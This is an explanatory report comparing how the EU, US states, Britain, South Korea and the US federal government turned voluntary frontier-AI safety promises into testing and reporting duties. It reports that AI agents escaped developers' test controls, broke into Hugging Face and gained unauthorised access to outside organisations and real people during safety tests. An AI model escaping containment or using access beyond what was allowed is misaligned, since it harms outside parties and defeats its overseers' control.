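xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The choice sits oddly with xAI's decision in August 2025 to soften its own promise about outside testers, since outside evaluation is the default under the Code. Enforcement of the Code could therefore restore some of what a company removes from its published policy.

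### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments that postponed parts of the AI Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to make decisions about people. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for those inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

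None of the changes that Yicai reports affects the duty to evaluate frontier models. The Commission's powers to enforce that duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, a year after the duty did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks and restrict a model's availability. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, along with higher pay and faster recruitment.

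The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August by sending its first formal requests for information, and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received these requests, some of which concerned copyright.

The first real dispute is about accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when more than 700 AI agents escaped its internal controls, and agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. These figures come from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Good evaluation requires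 testers to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, so a badly isolated test is itself dangerous. The Code already partly covers this by requiring signatories to keep models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to make escape less likely.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she also urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had gone further in September, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI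 models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies by early December and could open formal cases before the end of the month. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

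Any case would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the escapes. Faisal reports that Commission officials think the exemption ends once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

The lawyers' reading of the text is the more straightforward one for an unreleased model, but their argument is weaker if the model was already on the EU market when it was tested. Two of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, share names with models the company offers to customers, so their EU release dates may matter.

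If the lawyers win, a developer would still have to show by release day that it had evaluated its model. But the AI Office would have little authority over how the company ran those tests, or over models it used internally and never released. The Code's signatories have promised to manage risks throughout development, and the Commission could put political pressure on them to keep that promise. Whether it could fine them for breaking it depends on what the Act itself covers.

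## Which promises did US states write into law, and which did they drop?

American states have mostly let each company write its own rules and then made it unlawful to break them, whereas the European Union attached a detailed code to a vague legal duty to test. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since September 2025. California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

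### What S.B. 1047 would have required

S.B. 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with the largest modified versions of them. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before a developer started training, it had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant halting the training run, the model and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. It also needed a written safety protocol with a testing procedure, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.

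Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests and results so that others could repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it internally.

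From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's auditing rules. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

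Even this bill let the developer choose its tests, but it required the developer to take "reasonable care". A court could consider whether a company's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed a weak protocol.

Newsom argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

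These reasons don't explain what California did next. S.B. 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but limited its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it reaches fewer developers than a computing threshold alone would. Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained about this narrower reach, quoting a warning against company-size thresholds from the expert report Newsom had commissioned after the veto. The legislature dropped the required shutdown capability, the ban on risky releases, the audits and the board. The burden of those duties probably mattered at least as much as the scope problem Newsom described.

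### The three laws that passed

California and New York both use the 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model and the $500 million revenue threshold to define a large developer. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws differ more on deadlines and penalties.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
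|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

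The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The CSIS study gives a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but its analysis stops in June 2026, before the governor signed the bill. The split start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from models it uses only internally. The report is due by the day the model comes out and must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of risks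 from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar documents.

The assessments concern catastrophic risk, which all three states define narrowly. In the California and New York texts, it means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

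The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. A frightening test result does not count, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, California's law would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way or somebody had been hurt.

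Developers below the revenue threshold must report incidents and publish a much shorter transparency report. But the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller company that ignored these duties.

### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

None of these laws contains a list of tests. Instead, S.B. 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't. New York's law uses the same words.

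A company's framework might promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons, bring in outside experts and withhold any model that exceeds a stated threshold. If the company releases a model without running the tests, or releases one that exceeded the threshold, it has broken its framework and, in California, owes a penalty of up to $1 million. If it runs the tests but falsely claims that outside experts took part, it has broken a separate ban on misleading statements, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Seoul commitments contained similar promises, but a company that broke them faced only criticism.

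Suppose the framework says that the company "may" bring in outside experts and will "consider" the results when deciding on release. The company could skip the experts and release the model without breaking any law, because its duty is only as strong as the commitments it chose to write into the framework.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Read literally, this rule lets a company weaken a promise on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have broken it, and tell the public on 31 March. A court might hold instead that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. The text doesn't settle the point, and it sets no standard for the justification.

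### Is a thin duty worth having?

The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of S.B. 53, and its allies called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They saw the benefit in disclosure, since the state and the public would learn how companies managed risks they had not previously been required to discuss.

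Anthropic supported the bill for a related reason. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company argued that without a law, competition could increasingly push developers to cut their safety work and publish less about it. The bill makes it harder to cut back quietly because developers must publish and explain the change, but they can still do so openly, as several leading developers have done with their promises to pause.

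The list of ten topics also sets a minimum. A framework that omitted thresholds would arguably not be a "compliant document", and failing to publish a compliant document carries a separate penalty. That would matter for a company like Cohere, whose framework had no capability thresholds in December 2025, if the company were large enough for the law to apply. But the committee reads the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess risk. On that reading, a company could comply by admitting that it does very little.

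New York's wording is slightly tougher because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to implement the law. Large developers pay for the office, which has rulemaking authority and so may be able to specify what a detailed description must contain. In legalization theory's notation, the office gives New York a better claim than California to a capital D for delegation.

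Leaving specific tests out of a statute also makes practical sense, because testing methods change faster than legislatures can amend the law. A biological-weapons test written into law in 2024 might be useless by now, but that doesn't justify having no standard for judging the tests a company picks. S.B. 1047's "reasonable care" standard could have changed along with industry practice, and the legislature dropped it anyway.

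Enforcement may turn out to be a bigger problem than wording. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The legislature cut it from $10 million in the last round of amendments. Industry groups nevertheless called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. California's Department of Justice estimated that an earlier version of the bill would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost.

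### Five Seoul promises in three laws

The next table follows five of the companies' 2024 promises into the laws.

| Seoul promise | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Write one and comply with it | Same, "in detail" | Write one and update it yearly, from 2028 |
| Assess severe risks | Describe the approach; summarise assessments and results for each new model | Same | Similar |
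| Set thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses its own | Same | Closely follows the other two |
| Consider outside evaluation "as appropriate" | Describe the approach; disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Address it in the framework; separate annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Publish | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Same | Same, plus rules on publishing audit results |

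California and New York tightened the Seoul promise on publication the most. The Seoul signatories could withhold anything they judged would do more harm than good if disclosed. A developer in either state can redact only for specified reasons, such as trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify each redaction where it can, and keep the redacted text for five years. On outside evaluation, the two states mostly enacted the weaker half of the Seoul text, a promise to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

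The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks is missing from the table because no state requires it directly. S.B. 1047 would have banned such releases, and so would the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises that version as "prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks". Hochul had by then negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the March 2026 amendment replaced the text with one that has no ban.

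A promise not to release a dangerous model can still become enforceable in California if a company writes it into its own framework. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, to a set of vetted organisations. CSIS argues that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments but that no authority could have compelled it. That is nearly right, but California could have sought a penalty if Anthropic had made a general release that its published framework ruled out. S.B. 53 does not provide for an order to stop the release, which S.B. 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek from a court.

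### How outside checks came and went

Legislators have added and removed mandatory outside checks more often than any other part of these bills. *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2024 analysis of S.B. 1047, proposed audits from 2028. The final bill moved the date up to 2026, but it was vetoed. New York's first draft of the RAISE Act also required outside checks, but according to CSIS the requirement met "fierce opposition" and lawmakers removed it before the governor signed the bill.

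S.B. 53 began without an audit requirement. In June 2025 Newsom's expert group published a report favouring independent evaluation, and in July the legislature added a requirement for independent audits from 2030. It had removed the requirement by 5 September. The Assembly committee says that amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and notes that the audits had been in line with the expert report, but it doesn't say who objected to them. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted changes. Their quoted letter dates from after the cut and does not mention audits, so the public record supports attributing the cut to industry pressure in general, but not to a particular company.

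Supporters of S.B. 53 used the experts' slogan, "trust but verify", and Anthropic wrote that the bill put it into practice through disclosure. That is generous, because outsiders can read what companies disclose but get no access to check it. The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside auditors and testers are unprotected if they report a danger.

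Illinois went further than either state. Its bill had bipartisan sponsors and still required audits when the governor signed it. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who led the effort, said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

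The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists outside evaluation of models as a topic for that framework, separate from the annual audit, so a company whose framework promises little could pass easily. The audits should still reveal when a company skips a test it promised. In California, such a lapse may come to light only if an employee reports it.

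Apart from cost, the main argument against mandatory audits is that they might discourage people from becoming auditors, who are already in short supply. CSIS warns that Illinois and a pending Michigan bill both put duties on outside evaluators, who are often independent researchers and could face penalties. The delay until 2028 gives auditing firms time to form, but the first American test of mandatory audits is therefore more than a year away.

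### Nine frameworks compared

The CSIS study sets these bills beside similar texts. It compares six state bills, the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed. Four duties appear in all nine:

- write a safety framework
- publish it, perhaps with redactions
- assess the model's risks
- reduce those risks

The texts differ on who has duties, which models and risks they cover, and how bad an outcome must be to count. S.B. 1047 would have regulated cloud providers and auditors as well as developers. The EU covers smaller models and more kinds of risk. In May 2026, CSIS found public estimates for only three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen more that exceed only the EU's threshold. That count probably misses some models because it relies on outsiders' estimates of training runs. None of the three largest models comes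 from the developer of Claude, for instance, though the Illinois Senate Democrats expect their law to cover that company.

The agreement among the nine frameworks is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears, because several of the state bills copied one another. CSIS itself suggests that the final S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect" on New York and Massachusetts. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside checks but let developers decide whether to report incidents. Neither bill had passed when the study ended in June 2026. A federal law could still override all of these state rules.

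### Did the states rely on the international texts?

The record shows many similarities to the Seoul commitments but no explicit reliance on them. California's findings don't mention any summit, and the sponsors' letter in the Senate floor analysis refers to "voluntary commitments that companies have already made" without naming any. The letter does trace parts of the bill to the California expert report and to a transparency index from Stanford University.

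New York's findings repeat California's sentence about voluntary frameworks almost word for word, and they don't mention any international text either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the law closer to California's. The Illinois Senate Republicans say S.B. 315 followed both earlier laws. So if Seoul influenced New York and Illinois, it probably did so mainly through California, and its influence on California is uncertain.

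CSIS suggests that the texts are similar because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025, so one text need not be the source of another. Yoshua Bengio backed S.B. 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the code and the California report. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from a domestic source, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023.

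State lawmakers did draw on two international texts. S.B. 1047's definition of AI included the OECD's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives," which S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act then took from that bill. In its analysis of S.B. 53, the Assembly committee also repeatedly cited the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote for the Paris summit. The committee used the report as evidence that frontier models could be dangerous, but did not attribute any of the bill's duties to it.

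## What did the governments that signed the declarations do at home?

The United States and the two host countries, Britain and South Korea, signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Of the three, only South Korea has since passed a national law with safety duties for the most advanced models. Britain tests models with the companies' consent. The US federal government imposed a reporting duty in 2023, repealed it in 2025 and returned to testing in 2026 on a voluntary basis. California, New York and Illinois legislated while there was no federal law on testing frontier models.

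### Britain: testing by consent

The institute that Britain launched at Bletchley, now called the AI Security Institute, has no legal power to make companies submit models for testing. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 the British government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with both companies that record an intention to cooperate.

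The institute has had better access through companies' consent than a law like California's would give it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute switched off key safeguards against cyber misuse when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The institute disclosed that the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the tests. But it could not have ordered either company to change or withdraw a model.

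The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised to go further, with binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the new government's first King's Speech repeated the plan in vaguer terms. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain still had no binding testing duty on 30 July 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which includes Britain in its sample, found no such duty on model developers anywhere outside the EU as of that date.

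### South Korea: a statute with a high threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns industrial policy, labelling and "high-impact" uses of AI such as medical devices. Under a separate article, developers of the systems trained with the most computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on these measures.

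A government decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 computing operations, the same figure California uses. Schwab and colleagues chose countries for their sample partly because, by outside estimates, no developer based there had trained a model above that threshold. South Korea is in the sample, so as of July 2026 its safety duties probably applied to no South Korean company. That made the duties politically easy to adopt, but it also means that any enforcement would have to target foreign developers.

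The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and applies mainly to failures to label AI, appoint a local representative or obey a ministry order. A developer that neglected its risk assessment would therefore normally receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored the order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so none were due before January 2027.

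In legalization theory's notation, the act is roughly [O,p,d], like California's law. It requires developers to assess risks but doesn't prescribe a test. This is presumably why Schwab and colleagues, who treat risk assessment and model evaluation as separate categories, don't count the requirement as an evaluation duty. The act also isn't good evidence that the Seoul texts became binding law, because Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the summit, and the compute threshold matches American rules, not anything that governments signed in Seoul.

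### The American reporting duty and its repeal

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came two days before the Bletchley summit and was stricter than anything governments signed there. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies training models above 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-team test results to the government.

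Companies only had to report their test results, so a company that ran few tests had little to report. Still, this was the first binding rule in the United States on frontier testing, and it gave officials results that the public never saw. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version that would require regular reports, but did not finalize it before the election.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government kept its testing institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, officials expected CAISI to shift its focus from safety to faster development, but it continued to evaluate models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

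### Federal action against state laws

The new administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI in the absence of federal rules. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress.

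In March 2026, the White House (2026) sent Congress a National Policy Framework for AI, a short list of recommendations for legislation. CSIS describes the framework's goal as a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. States continued to pass their own laws, and Illinois enacted an audit requirement four months later.

The administration supported testing frontier models for national security risks but objected to imposing legal requirements on developers, especially requirements that differed from state to state. CSIS points out that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to lead in evaluating these risks, an aim it shared with several of the state bills.

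### What changed after Mythos

That position faced a test in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organisations because of the risk it posed to software security. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that would have been a licensing system, which is stricter than the EU's rules.

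In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate their models before and after release and do related research. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering such a step. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, and the department said it had renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities. All five agreements are voluntary.

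The order Trump signed on 2 June also left participation voluntary. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026) that the government should be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable national security risk.

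Ten days later the government did roughly that, issuing an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Forlini writes that this effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen the models' security. The most forceful federal action on a frontier model so far was therefore based on trade law, not on the summit declarations or the voluntary framework. It showed that a company's consent matters less when the government can use another statute.

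### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan, but the administration decided not to publish it.

Nolan's account of the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing and from other press reports. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, though one of her sources said it doesn't define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. Companies should submit a nearly finished model, which officials from several agencies review in a secure environment. Companies often use unreleased models internally, but even the developer's own staff would have limited access during the review. Under the June order, the director of the National Security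 Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that may be classified.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is an odd gap in a national security policy, since the strongest Chinese models are open-weight.

People who agree on little else complained about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", and Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

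Some of it may need to stay secret, because a published benchmark for dangerous cyber skills could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. That reason applies better to test questions than to thresholds, timetables or the list of companies that get early access. Secrecy also prevents voluntary practice from becoming law in the usual way. California could require safety frameworks because companies had published theirs, but legislators cannot copy a threshold that is kept secret from them.

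### The accord of 29 September

By September several developers had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission during safety tests, and some executives were calling for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump met industry leaders at the White House and signed a one-page text, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with six of them: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

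webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
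2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

This is similar to how listed companies handle their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and a board audit committee. The third layer is firmer than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had also signed, because it calls for outside scrutiny without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the outsider judges the controls and need not test the model. The layers also omit the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a threshold at which the company must hold a model back.

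Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for misleading the public. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*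 (Carter, 2026). Even if this is the oversight he had in mind, the accord still has no penalty for companies that break it.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...", and that they would carry out the measures either way. This doesn't commit them to supporting a bill, and a lobbyist could quote their stated intention to act without a law as a reason not to pass one.

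Commentators and signatories disagree mostly about what comes after the accord. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) interpreted this in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* to mean that he considered the matter settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected that path and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

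Pascal is right that the accord gives the federal government nothing to enforce. But it could gain some legal force in California if a company writes the four layers into its safety framework under S.B. 53, one of the state laws that the administration wants to override.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published the clearest plans for a federal testing duty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint line by line and contrasts it with the proposal Anthropic released eight days later. The table compares both plans with the measures the government has adopted.

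| Measure | Compulsory? | Who examines the model | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–2025 | Yes, reporting only | The developer | No |
| Pre-release framework, June 2026 | No | Federal officials | Not under the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The developer; an outsider assesses its controls | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | CAISI | No |
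| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | A regime modelled on aviation safety | Yes, and it can reverse one |

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could also release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan therefore argues that the duty would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. She also warns that Congress could override state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop tests for some of the listed risks, such as loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. California's law would then be gone before its replacement worked.

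OpenAI presents its plan as building on the White House voluntary commitments, CAISI's agreements, the EU Code of Practice, the company's work with the British institute and the three state laws. This documents a link from soft law to a proposed binding rule, although the list doesn't include the Seoul commitments, and a company's proposal is still far from becoming a statute.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the June order had put much of it. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to legislation. House Speaker Mike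 Johnson said technology had made an earlier House AI task force's principles obsolete.

### How common are binding rules elsewhere?

Schwab and colleagues studied jurisdictions that must govern models built by other countries' companies. Their sample is the European Union and nineteen others: Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia. They chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, then checked that it covered a wide range of economic and diplomatic weight.

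Five researchers read the original texts of laws, decrees, official guidance, strategies and proposals between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibitions and the means to detect breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They counted a text only if it defined general-purpose AI or responded to risks specific to it, and they normally recorded one provision per section of a document. If they searched a country fully and found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence, which most policy trackers don't do.

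Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding texts did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategies, so a document was rarely both binding and precise. Prohibitions targeted what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, and officials can usually enforce restrictions on use only after someone has misused the system.

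The percentage is a rough measure because a strict duty and a trivial one each count once, and a law divided into many sections can produce more records than a short one. The team left out military and national security rules, as well as companies' voluntary commitments, which would have lowered the binding share. The finding about evaluation duties doesn't depend on how records are counted. Seventeen of the twenty signed the Bletchley Declaration (all but Peru, South Africa and Taiwan), and of those only the EU has itself imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. That duty covers France and Germany as EU members.

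Part of the reason may be that such countries doubt their own laws would change anything. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that states without a frontier developer have little influence over how companies build models, and should concentrate on how people use them. A company can also sell the same model everywhere and write extra paperwork for the strict markets. The opposing argument is that safety measures which change the model itself are expensive to vary by country, so one large market can set the standard for all. That may be true of the EU, but the argument is weak for a country the size of Chile acting alone. Even so, the study finds that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

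### Why the three countries diverged

A change of government best explains the American repeal, since Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. He could do so that quickly because the duty rested on an executive order. South Korea's parliament passed its act during a political crisis that removed the president, and the law still took effect on schedule under his successor. Britain's change of government brought in a party that had promised binding rules, but it did not enact them.

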